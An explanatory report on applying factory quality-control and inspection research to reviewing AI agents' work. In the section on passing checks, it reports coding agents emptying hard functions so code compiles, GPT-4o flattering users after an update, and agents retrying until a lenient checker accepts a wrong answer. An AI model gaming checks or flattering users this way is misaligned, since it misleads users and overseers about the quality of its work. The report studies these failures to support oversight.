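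Agents can also ask their questions before they start, when a misunderstanding has done no damage yet. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared coding agents that had to finish asking before they wrote any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. It tested two models. With one, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. With the other, the counts were 29 and three. An agent that learns something halfway through has to revise the work it has already done, and these agents seem to have done that poorly.

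In an experiment with 180 participants, *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people accepted a faulty answer 66% of the time if the model had first asked clarifying questions, and 57% if it hadn't. They also reported the error less often after clarifying questions, in 30% of cases compared with 38%. The differences are modest and could partly be chance, but a manager shouldn't assume that an agent has understood the replies because it asked sensible questions.

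The same experiment suggests why Toyota made stopping an obligation. At the end, participants said whether they had noticed each error or suspected that something was wrong. They had reported 72% of the errors they noticed, but when they only suspected a problem, they had reported it 1% of the time and accepted the faulty passage 90% of the time. A clerk who has a vague doubt about an invoice will probably let it through too, unless her manager has told her that a doubt is reason enough to stop.

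## The case that factory methods do not fit agent work

Sceptics about factory methods start from the difference between repeated and one-off work. A worker at NUMMI who pulled the cord over a loose bolt knew what a tight one felt like because she fitted the same bolt about once a minute. Nobody has that kind of experience with work that an agent produces only once, in response to a request that may still be changing. Programmers were arguing about this difference long before AI agents existed.

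### Design and production

In a factory, engineers design a part once and machines make it thousands of times. Sampling plans and control charts mostly apply to the manufacturing. iSixSigma's *Doing Some Software Six Sigma and Agile Mythbusting* points out that a few good engineers can build one working example of almost anything, while much of the value and risk in hardware lies in delivering many exact copies.

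Software hardly has a production stage. Reeves (1992) argued in *What Is Software Design?* that an engineering design is complete when a separate team can build the product from the documents without the designers' help. In software, only the source code meets that standard, and a compiler does the building for almost nothing. A programmer writing code is therefore still designing. This would explain why programmers rewrite even small pieces of code during testing, while a rework rate above 100% would be unacceptable in a factory.

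Reeves added that requirements often change during design, and that some problems appear only when someone runs the program. On one of his projects, the team discovered late that two modules had to work in a particular order, but the structure of one module didn't allow it. They patched that module until every new fix was likely to break an older one.

Much of what companies ask of agents is design in this sense. For example, a firm may ask an agent for a single report on whether to open a shop in Lyon. There is no batch to sample from, and the quality of the agent's last report, on a warehouse lease, is a poor guide to the quality of this one. The directors may discover what they wanted to know only after reading a draft, so a chapter that met their original request may not meet the revised one.

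Two competent directors may also disagree about whether a cautious sales forecast is sensible or evasive. Deming wanted managers to define such terms before they counted defects. That works for "the right account", but if any two reviewers could apply a definition of "a sensible forecast" in the same way, it would probably test for little more than whether a forecast was included.

Reeves's argument is much weaker when applied to the invoice agents, because they run the same design (the model, the instructions and the tools) a thousand times a day.

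### The dispute over software quality

Software companies had a practical interest in this question. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense, published a model for rating how mature an organisation's processes were. Raczynski writes in *Is Statistical Process Control Applicable to Software Development Processes?* that no organisation could rise above level 3 of the model without statistical process control, the use of control charts like Shewhart's.

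Some companies also tried six sigma, a quality method that began at Motorola. The name refers to a process whose tolerance limits lie six standard deviations from its target. For example, if a shaft should be 20 mm thick, give or take 0.06 mm, a process with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm meets that standard. In *Can a manufacturing quality model work for software?*, Binder (1997) concluded that this approach to hardware quality does not work for software. One obstacle is that a program has no equivalent of the shaft's thickness, so nobody can measure how far a wrong account code lies outside its tolerance.

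*Point/Counterpoint* (Weller, Card and colleagues, 2008) presents both sides of the debate over statistical control in software work. Ed Weller and David Card thought it was useful for key subprocesses under the right conditions. Bob Raczynski and Bill Curtis replied that software tasks vary in skill level, component complexity and project conditions, and that this variation severely weakens control charts.

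Raczynski's longer article explains why with the example of a factory that makes iron screws. If the factory starts alternating iron with brass, the two metals will vary in different ways, and limits wide enough for both will hide changes in either. Software teams mix different kinds of work all the time. They could separate the data by kind of work, but each group would often be too small to be useful.

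An agent's error rate also depends on its mix of tasks. Suppose an agent gets 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones wrong. Its error rate is 3.8% in a week when a tenth of its tasks are hard, and 9.2% when four tenths are, even though the agent hasn't changed. A manager could track the two groups separately if she knew beforehand which tasks were hard. But if the agent does fifty tasks a week of ten different kinds, she has only about five of each kind to judge by.

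Raczynski also doubted that anyone could compare defect counts between programs. A company that finds 20 defects in 100,000 feet of one supplier's cable and 10 in 10,000 feet of another's can divide by length and see that the first has one-fifth as many defects per foot. Code has no unit comparable to a foot of cable. Raczynski printed two programs with 31 statements each and the same score on a standard measure of complexity, but one is trivial and the other would take an experienced programmer some time to understand. Counting defects per page would be an equally unfair way to compare an agent's reports.

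Another of his objections fits agents less well. He argues that an engineer can replace a worn roller in a screw machine, but a manager can do little about a code reviewer who is performing badly because of a divorce. Agents have no private lives to affect their work, and an engineer can rerun one with the same model, instructions and input. But if the fault is in the model, a company that only rents the model can't repair it.

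Some software teams did report good results with statistical process control. Weller (2000), in *Practical applications of statistical process control*, used inspection and test data to predict the quality of a major release after shipment, and reported that such methods can repay their cost. Baldassarre, Boffoli and Caivano, in *Statistical Process Control for Software*, accept that software differs from manufacturing but think teams can adapt the methods. A software team can rework a faulty product instead of scrapping it, and can stop work cheaply. It can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a factory, recalculate its limits more often, and look for trends instead of reacting to single bad results.

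Baldassarre and colleagues concede that few studies describe successful uses of the method. Raczynski had expected to find hundreds, since the official model had required it for over a decade. He found only a few, and most of the work in them had gone into the charts, leaving the processes unimproved. He still advised inspecting more code, because in his experience many organisations inspected very little of it.

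The Space Shuttle's flight software is a better argument for the factory tradition, especially for built-in quality. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), whenever its developers found a fault, they removed it, identified its cause, corrected the weakness that had let it escape earlier detection, and searched the rest of the software for similar faults. None of these steps requires making the same thing twice, but together they require a lot of people. About 275 worked on roughly 2 million lines of code, and few companies would take that much care over a single report, such as one about a shop in Lyon.

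### One flaw in every copy

Two lathes wear separately, so one can make bad parts while the other still makes good ones. Copies of an agent share a model and usually their instructions, so a flaw in either affects every copy. The Space Shuttle carried four computers that ran identical flight software and compared their results every few milliseconds. This protected the crew if one computer failed, but a mistake in the software would have been in all four. The Shuttle had a backup system for that case, and no crew had needed it by the time of the National Research Council's account.

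Claude Code users had a similar experience in the spring of 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the program's default reasoning effort to shorten waiting times. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company's tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. A bug followed on 26 March, and on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) reports that the model itself never changed.

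Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and at first its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It had fixed all three by 20 April. A company that relied on Claude Code during those weeks had a different process from its process in February, even if the company itself had changed nothing.

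A model asked the same question again may repeat its mistake. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models that interpret images traced paths and answered with a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. Errors on different items are less closely linked. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when it answered each one independently, but did find one when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The invoice agents share their instructions, so some of their errors probably occur together too.

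Identical agents can also look more reliable than they are. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that they may all fail on the same unusual input, and that their agreement is then mistaken for confirmation. Using several models should help, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often share errors too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find an advantage in spreading decisions across several algorithms, provided that these are at least as good as the single algorithm they replace. A company that gives half its invoices to a worse model for variety may simply get more errors.

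For a manager who samples, a repeated flaw is easier to deal with than unrelated errors, because finding one instance can lead to the rest. The form with two dates spoils 20 of the day's 1,000 invoices. A random sample of fifty has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and over three days of such samples the chance rises above 95%. Once a reviewer recognises the cause, she can search for the supplier's name and find the others, much as the Shuttle's developers searched for similar faults, whereas she would have to find twenty unrelated errors one by one.

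### Passing the check without doing the job

Checks on agents can change the work itself, whereas a gauge has no effect on the next shaft that a lathe cuts. Developers train models to score well, engineers adjust instructions until the tests pass, and an agent may keep trying until a program accepts its answer. All three practices favour work that passes, whether or not it does the job. For example, Sumner's agents emptied difficult functions to make their code compile.

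A much larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it began flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users had liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, and OpenAI released it. Users' approval is not a reasonable measure of quality when a model can earn it by flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

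Cheap reruns can cause a similar problem. A factory that scraps a part loses the metal and the machine time, but an agent's failed attempt may cost only a few cents. Suppose each attempt is right with probability a, independently of the others. A program accepts every right answer, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability g. If the agent tries until the program accepts something, the probability that the accepted answer is wrong is

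(1 − a)g / (a + (1 − a)g).

If the program accepts one wrong answer in ten, the results are:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Average number of attempts | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 47% |
| 2% | 8.5 | 83% |

Reruns are well worth doing on tasks that the agent can usually do, but on tasks that are far too hard for it, most of the answers that eventually pass are wrong. A high number of attempts is therefore a useful sign that a passing answer may be wrong, which is another reason to limit retries.

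Rerunning also doesn't undo actions that have already taken effect. A company that discards an agent's work and starts again can't take back an email that a customer has read.

### Severity and risk-based selection

An error rate ignores severity, so most of the losses can come from errors that barely affect it. Suppose that 3% of invoices have ordinary errors costing $200 each, and that one in 10,000 causes a loss of $500,000, perhaps because the agent pays a forged bill. Over ten working days, the agents will process 10,000 invoices and make about 300 ordinary errors, costing $60,000. They will also make one severe error on average, which accounts for almost 90% of the losses. As before, a random 5% sample has a 5% chance of including that invoice.

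Factories inspect critical parts more strictly because defects in them can be dangerous. A car maker can do this because it knows before inspection that a brake matters more than an ashtray. When an agent handles invoices, however, they all go through the same process, and how dangerous an error is depends on what each invoice contains.

Risk-based selection means choosing items for review by how likely an error is and how much it would cost. An $80 invoice with a 10% chance of a wrong payment has an expected loss of at most $8. A $400,000 invoice with a 0.1% chance has an expected loss of at most $400, so a reviewer should read it first.

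Suppose the manager can still afford 500 reviews for every 10,000 invoices. A program flags the 200 invoices with a new supplier or changed bank details, and her staff read all of them. They use the other 300 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 9,800. If a share h of severe errors falls in the flagged group, the chance that someone reads a given severe one is

h + (1 − h) × 300/9,800.

When h is 90%, that chance is about 90%, compared with 5% for the random sample. When h is 50%, the chance is about 52%. If the flagged invoices are no riskier than the rest, h is 2% and the chance falls to 5%. If the program flags none of the dangerous invoices, the chance is 3%, and the manager would have done better to choose all 500 at random.

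The manager will find it hard to estimate h. At this rate the company has about 25 severe errors in a year of 250 working days. Even if the program flags 90% of them, two or three a year will fall outside the flagged group, where her staff have only a 3% chance of reading each one. She will usually discover these errors only after the company has lost money. Fraudsters may also work out the rule and send bills just below the amount that triggers a review. The random reviews are still worth keeping, because they can reveal more common errors in a group of invoices that she had thought safe.

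The Shuttle's developers faced a more extreme version of this problem. To show by testing alone that their software failed less than once in ten million hours, they would have needed 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years, by the rule of three (three divided by the failure rate). The National Research Council therefore held that confidence in such software has to come from evidence about the process that produced it. For the invoices, too, the restricted payment tool protects against forged bank details better than any sample does.

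### Which factory ideas survive

Raczynski sorts processes by how much the inputs and the steps change from one run to the next. In manufacturing, both are virtually identical. In code inspection they differ every time but stay within the same class. If either belongs to a different class, he hardly counts the runs as the same process. Agent tasks also differ in how far people can agree on a correct result, and the two considerations together give a rough order:

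| Task | What repeats | Factory ideas that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and other routine documents | The procedure and the kind of input | Nearly all, including sampling plans and control charts |
| Refunds, insurance approvals and similar decisions | The rules, though cases vary in difficulty | Sampling within groups of similar cases, with full review of the costliest |
| Changes to existing software | The tests and most of the code | Automated checks, stopping rules and the search for causes |
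| One-off reports | Small operations, such as citing a figure | Sampling within a report, and agreement on requirements before the work starts |
| Open-ended research | Little except the tools and some methods | Stopping rules, saved records and checks on separate steps |

The boundaries aren't sharp. Invoices from a supplier in a new country may need as much judgement as an insurance claim, and some software changes, such as updating the same setting in 300 files, are close to factory work.

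A writer in Quality Digest who doubts the benefits of Six Sigma for software distinguishes operations, which are ongoing and repetitive, from projects, which are temporary and unique. But a project can contain many operations. An agent's report on whether to open a shop in Lyon might cite 400 figures, and each one either matches its source or doesn't. An editor can treat the figures as a batch, check 50 at random, and send the report back if several are wrong. She still has to judge whether Lyon is a good place for the shop. This sampling is close to Weller and Card's advice to apply statistics to key subprocesses.

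Research agents leave even more to the reader. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined agents that carry out whole empirical studies and describes them in its subtitle as "methodologically diverse, empirically consistent, interpretively vulnerable". If other research agents are similar, a program can rerun their calculations, but someone who knows the subject has to read the argument from the results to the conclusion.

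## How many defects human inspectors find

Whichever factory ideas carry over, someone still has to read part of the work. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that this person finds either every defective item or four in five. Since the early 20th century, researchers have studied how well people inspect manufactured parts, and their results are a reasonable first guide to what the manager can expect from her clerks.

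### Inspecting parts for nuclear weapons

Judi See, who studies human performance at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the research since the 1950s in *Visual inspection* (2012). *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarised the results. Error rates of 20% to 30% are common, and inspectors miss defects more often than they reject sound items. Performance varies a lot between inspectors and changes over time, and no defect is so obvious that every inspector finds it.

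She then tested people who inspect parts for nuclear weapons. They had all spent at least a year in a job that involved regular inspection, and they first trained until they reached 90% accuracy. The parts were small foil tabs from components that matter for both detonation and safety. There were eight kinds of defect, from tears to fingerprints, and some were a matter of degree, such as folds, which were acceptable if small enough. Each inspector judged 100 tabs, rated their confidence in each decision, and then judged another 40 that had left an earlier inspector unsure.

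In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. She considers 85% not much better than an industry average of 80%, and says it came with an unusually high scrap rate. In early results, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the kind of defect. The inspectors said their daily work was more demanding than the test, so they may do worse on the job.

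### Where the 80% figure comes from

People who work in quality often credit the 80% figure to Juran. In *100% Inspection*, a discussion on a quality forum, a user named RCW asked where he had said it. One reply agreed that Juran had put inspection at 80% accurate at best, and another said the original study was about complicated circuit boards, but nobody gave a title or page. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* also credits Juran, but with a figure of about 87%.

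Drury and Fox (1975) are a firmer source. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, cites them for error rates of 20% to 30% on most inspection tasks. That puts 80% accuracy at the optimistic end, and accuracy isn't strictly a detection rate, since an error can also be a false rejection. The paper also mentions error rates as low as one in 1,000 for very simple accept-or-reject tasks, and cites detection rates of around 50% for inspectors who look for surface cracks with a penetrating dye.

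A reasonable rough estimate is that people inspecting manufactured parts find 80% of the defects, but for a particular task that figure could easily be off by 30 percentage points.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A detection rate means little without the false rejection rate. An inspector who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, and one who rejects 85% of items at random will find 85% of the defective ones.

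Signal detection theory separates an inspector's ability from their willingness to reject. Suppose that each item leaves the inspector with some degree of suspicion. Defective items arouse more suspicion on average, but a few look fine and some sound ones look odd, so the two groups overlap. The inspector rejects every item whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, then

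d′ = z(s) − z(w),

where s is the detection rate, w is the share of sound items that the inspector rejects, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the curve.

For See's inspectors, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.35) is −0.385, so d′ is about 1.42. (This is approximate, because it uses averages across 82 people.) The same formula shows how clerks with this sensitivity would do on the day's 1,000 invoices, 30 of them wrong, if they were more or less willing to reject:

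| Sound invoices rejected | Detection rate | Wrong invoices caught, of 30 | Sound invoices rejected, of 970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 85% | 25 or 26 | 340 |
| 20% | 72% | 22 | 194 |
| 10% | 56% | 17 | 97 |
| 5% | 41% | 12 | 48 or 49 |
| 1% | 18% | 5 | 10 |

The inspectors in all five rows are equally able. If the manager complained about the 340 good invoices on her desk, the clerks could cut them to about 49 by becoming less suspicious, but they would then miss more than half of the bad ones. To catch more errors without rejecting more good invoices, they need greater sensitivity, which requires better information, clearer definitions or more skill. A clerk who finds 80% of the errors and rejects only 2% of the good invoices has a d′ of about 2.9, which makes her a much better inspector than See's 85% group despite her lower detection rate.

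### Rare defects

The threshold helps to explain why inspectors may miss more when defects are rare. An inspector who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false rejection equally, should set the threshold at

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

standard deviations above the average sound item. The second term grows as the error rate p falls, because a slightly odd-looking item is then more likely to be a sound one. For an inspector with a d′ of 3, this gives:

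| Defective items | Detection rate | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 7% |
| 10% | 78% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 21% | under 0.01% |

If only 1% of items were defective, an inspector who kept the threshold from the first row would make about 67 mistakes per 1,000 items, nearly all of them false rejections. With the higher threshold, she would make about six mistakes but miss half of the defects.

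Few inspectors do this calculation, and the table exaggerates the problem if they already treat misses as worse than false alarms. But research supports the general pattern. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* reports that in many studies both kinds of error changed systematically with the quality of incoming items. See and colleagues say that at defect rates of one in a million, people no longer find defects effectively, so factories watch for signs that the process has shifted.

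Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. If the engineer fixes the form with two dates and the error rate falls from 3% to 1%, a clerk whose detection rate followed the table would miss about five wrong invoices a day under full review. That is better than the 11 she missed before, but she would have missed fewer than four if her detection rate had stayed the same.

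The manager can get the clerk to catch more errors by making clear that a miss costs more than a false rejection. If a miss costs $200, a false rejection costs $4 for a second look, and 1% of invoices contain errors, a clerk using the best threshold catches about 90% of the faulty invoices and rejects 4% of the sound ones. A clerk whose manager complains about every false rejection will probably not use that threshold.

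### Time, fatigue and complicated items

See and colleagues say that inspection consists mainly of two hard steps, searching for something suspicious and then deciding whether it is a defect. If an inspector finds 80% of the suspicious spots and judges 90% of those correctly, they detect 72% of the defects. Colin Drury, one of See's co-authors, combined the two steps in a model in 1975. Across 11 data sets, its predictions matched inspectors' hits and false alarms well in all but one case.

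Time pressure mostly harms the search. If an inspector's eyes wander over an item at random, the chance of finding the defect within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time to find it. If T is one minute, an inspector finds 63% of the defects in one minute and 95% in three. But See and colleagues cite her finding that inspectors with too much time raise more false alarms.

Inspectors also tire during long shifts. The same paper cites a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection, because attention fades. At three minutes each, a person can check 40 invoices in that time, so even the manager's daily sample of fifty should include a break. Having a machine do the searching can make fatigue worse, because a person who only monitors the machine has less to keep them alert.

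An item's complexity also affects how many errors inspectors make, according to *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control*. A clerk will probably review a 40-line invoice with three tax rates and a credit note less reliably than a one-line bill for printer paper, even if they spend longer on the invoice.

### Vague standards

If nobody has defined a defect, inspectors choose their own thresholds, which can drift. Torbeck (2010), a statistician, describes a drug company whose inspectors began rejecting over 20% of its vials, up from about 5%, because of spots on the stoppers. The supervisors gave them a chart of spot sizes and discussed doubtful cases with them. Within one shift, the share of vials judged defective because of spots fell to between 2% and 5%. Such a quick drop suggests that the inspectors' thresholds had changed, rather than the stoppers.

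Deming thought that, too often, whether an item passed depended more on how it was inspected than on how it was made. In *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), he set out to measure how far inspection results depend on the inspector, and to work out what records a company should keep to improve inspectors' work.

Reviewers' mistakes affect how often the manager accepts a batch under her sampling plan, which allows one rejected invoice in fifty. With perfect reviewers and an error rate of 3%, she accepts 56% of batches. If the reviewers miss a fifth of the wrong invoices, she accepts 66%. If they also reject 2% of the sound ones, and nobody checks those rejections, she accepts 36%. With false rejections as common as in See's experiment, she would practically never accept a batch, even one with no errors. According to *Integrating Human Factors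 Models into Statistical Quality Control*, statisticians can redesign a plan to allow for inspectors' errors, but they usually assume that the errors occur at a constant rate.

### Sending a second inspector

RCW's managers responded to a run of missing labels by ordering more people to check each product. However, RCW had heard that inspectors find only 60% of problems, instead of 80%, when they know that others will look too. If two inspectors each find 80% of defects and work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a given defect is 96%. One reply on the forum argued for a similar drop by multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 to get 64%, which is the chance that both inspectors find the defect. Another poster corrected this with an example of 100 defects, in which the first inspector leaves 20 and the second leaves four.

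If two inspectors each find 70% of the defects, and what one misses doesn't depend on what the other misses, both should miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and together they should find 91%. In practice they will probably find fewer, because inspectors tend to miss the same defects.

Suppose that three quarters of the defects are easy and a quarter are hard, and that an inspector has a 90% chance of finding each easy defect and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. These chances are roughly the extremes in See's early results. One inspector finds 70% of all defects. Two find 99% of the easy defects but only 19% of the hard ones, or 79% in all. Three find about 82%, whereas they would find 97% if every defect had the same 70% chance of being found. The total is lower because the same defects are hard for every inspector, even though none of them is lazy or influenced by the others.

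Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, divide the dependence between two actions into five levels, from zero to complete. One simple way to express it is to say that if an inspector misses a share m of defects, a second inspector misses a share

m + k(1 − m)

of those that the first one missed, where k runs from 0 for independent inspectors to 1 for inspectors who always miss the same things. With m at 30%, two inspectors find 91% of the defects when k is 0, about 80% when k is one half, and 70% when k is 1. In the example with easy and hard defects, k is about 0.57.

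The second inspector also receives a batch with fewer defects, since the first has removed some. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* describes a "fault rate effect", in which detection falls with each further round of inspection. The formula for the best threshold gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. At an error rate of 3%, the first inspector, with a d′ of 3, finds 63% of the defects, which leaves an error rate of about 1.1%. The second finds half of the remaining defects, so together they find about 82%. They would have found 87% if the second had used the same threshold as the first.

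Inspectors can also take less care because somebody else is checking, which is the problem Deming described at the plant with five signatures. If two independent inspectors would each find 70% of defects alone, their combined rate falls back to 70% once each finds only 45%. RCW's figure of 60% for three people would require each of them to find just 26%. That seems extreme, and no one on the forum produced a study to support it, but a smaller loss of care could still waste much of the money spent on the second inspector.

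Adding inspectors also increases false rejections. If either of two people can reject an item, and each independently rejects 5% of sound items, together they reject almost 10%. Requiring both to agree would cut that to 0.25%, but if each finds 70% of defects, they would then catch only 49%.

See tested a less laborious form of repeated inspection, in which a second person looked again only at items the first was unsure about. It was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy, although her early data had suggested that it might help. One likely reason is that an inspector who overlooks a tear has no reason to feel unsure about the part. The manager should therefore be careful about asking clerks to pass on only the invoices they doubt. If she wants a second opinion, the second clerk should also read some of the invoices the first was confident about, without seeing the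 first clerk's decisions.

### Training, aids and feedback

See's review lists training, inspection procedures and equipment as the main ways to improve inspection. Selecting better inspectors is harder. Ann Speed, another of See's co-authors, has collected data from more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners in seven studies. The screeners differed widely in how well they detected threats, but no test her team tried, including tests of eyesight, reasoning and visual search, explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

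Training can help inspectors search. In one study that See and colleagues cite, novice aircraft inspectors found more defects after watching where experts looked in a virtual aircraft. Teaching inspectors how defects affect a part should reduce false alarms, because they learn which blemishes are harmless. But training doesn't guarantee accuracy on a hard task. See's inspectors rejected 35% of the good parts just after training to 90% accuracy.

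Aids and procedures may be a cheaper place to start. Inspectors whom See observed at a weapon components plant compared parts directly with a standard, looked for one kind of defect at a time, and took breaks from inspection by doing other work. An abstract in *Sample records for visual inspection process*, a collection of research summaries, describes a factory that was losing $298,240 a year through rejections. It introduced a fixed inspection sequence and templates with less glare, had its inspectors use magnifying glasses less, and stopped them from checking components that an electrical test already covered. Customers then found a smaller percentage of defects. The factory made these changes together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered, but the last is easy to copy. For example, a clerk doesn't need to add up an invoice that a program has already added up.

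Feedback is on See's list of factors that affect inspectors, and ordinary inspection provides very little of it. A clerk hears about a good invoice that she rejected as soon as somebody objects, but she may never hear about a bad one that she passed. That could teach her to reject less, which is the wrong lesson if misses cost more. (Supervisors can correct this by planting known errors.)

### From parts to documents and code

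None of these inspectors were reading invoices or code, so the figures shouldn't be applied to that work. Drury does see inspection and auditing as closely related, though, and describes auditing as inspection applied to systems.

Findings about the decision step seem most likely to apply to documents. A clerk unsure about an account code needs a threshold, just as an inspector unsure about a fold in foil does. She has the same reasons to become less suspicious when errors are rare, or to relax when a colleague will check her work. Written standards and examples of borderline cases should help her for the same reason a chart of spots helped Torbeck's inspectors.

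Findings about lighting, glare, eyesight and scanning patterns concern visual search and probably matter much less when reading documents. A clerk checking a familiar invoice hardly has to search, because she knows where to find the date and the total. She can still look straight at a wrong account code and accept it, because she can judge it only by looking up what the company bought. Readers certainly tire too, but there is no particular reason to expect the same two-hour limit to apply to them.

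Code review involves more searching than invoice review. A programmer checking a 2,000-line change has to find the suspicious line and then work out what it does. The error may be in how two distant lines interact, with nothing wrong in either. A missing line is even harder to find, because she has to know that it should have been there.

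## How well people, tests and models review agent output

Inspection research is only a rough guide to how well people review documents and code, but some recent studies measure how well they review AI output. Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients are the most similar to the manager's clerks, because both read a finished document and decide whether to send it out.

### Doctors checking AI drafts

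Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not properly address the errors, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). If that range applies to each error, the detection rate was 25% to 35%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics.

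If the clerks did as badly, they would miss about 21 of the day's 30 wrong invoices even after reviewing every invoice. The experiment was small, and no real patient was at risk, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and inspectors tend to miss more when defects are rare, so physicians might do worse in a clinic where the AI seldom makes mistakes.

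Checking an AI's draft more carefully may use up the time the draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. According to a summary by C4TBH, the study found that editing an AI's draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

### Overreliance and lack of expertise

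A doctor who misses a wrong dose in a draft may not know the right one, or she may know it but approve the draft because it looked finished. The second case is overreliance, which needs a different remedy because more medical training won't help. Biro's figures can't be used to separate the two causes, because they don't include what the same physicians would have written unaided.

One way to separate them is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts followed it across an important threshold, 25%, only 67 times. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and led the expert to abandon a correct answer in the other 38. Ignorance can't explain those 38 cases, which are about 7% of the 560 assessments.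 The rate must be higher when the advice was wrong, because the 560 include many assessments with correct advice. Time pressure didn't change how often experts abandoned correct answers, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Deciding before they saw the AI's answer probably helped these experts. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A clerk who opens an invoice with the account code already filled in lacks this protection, because the clerk sees the AI's answer first.

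Expertise helps when the AI is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside each one. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of those 12 mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% of the others. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so their results on those cases would have given a manager little idea which readers could catch its mistakes. Even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and most of that drop seems to be due to overreliance.

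*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many experiments on overreliance used online workers, who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker effects, or none. But Biro's physicians and Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so the manager shouldn't rely on her clerks' experience alone.

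Making corrections easier can help reviewers fix more errors. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. If a clerk can approve an invoice with one click but has to fill in a six-field form to reject it, some bad invoices will go through because of the form. Explanations from the agent help less reliably. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when they make the answer much easier to check than to work out. A link to the relevant line of the order would probably help the clerk more than a paragraph defending the agent's choice of account code.

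### People reviewing AI-written code

Programmers seem to look longer at code that they believe an AI wrote. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictitious AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign that they read them more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more.

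Novices can do well if they can also test what they read. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) inserted small bugs into some of the code that an AI wrote for 917 students, in addition to the AI's own mistakes. About 90% of the 2,636 sessions ended in success. This isn't a detection rate, because a session could run over several turns. Also, a student whose program fails knows that something is wrong even if she missed the bug, whereas a doctor reading a drafted message gets no such signal.

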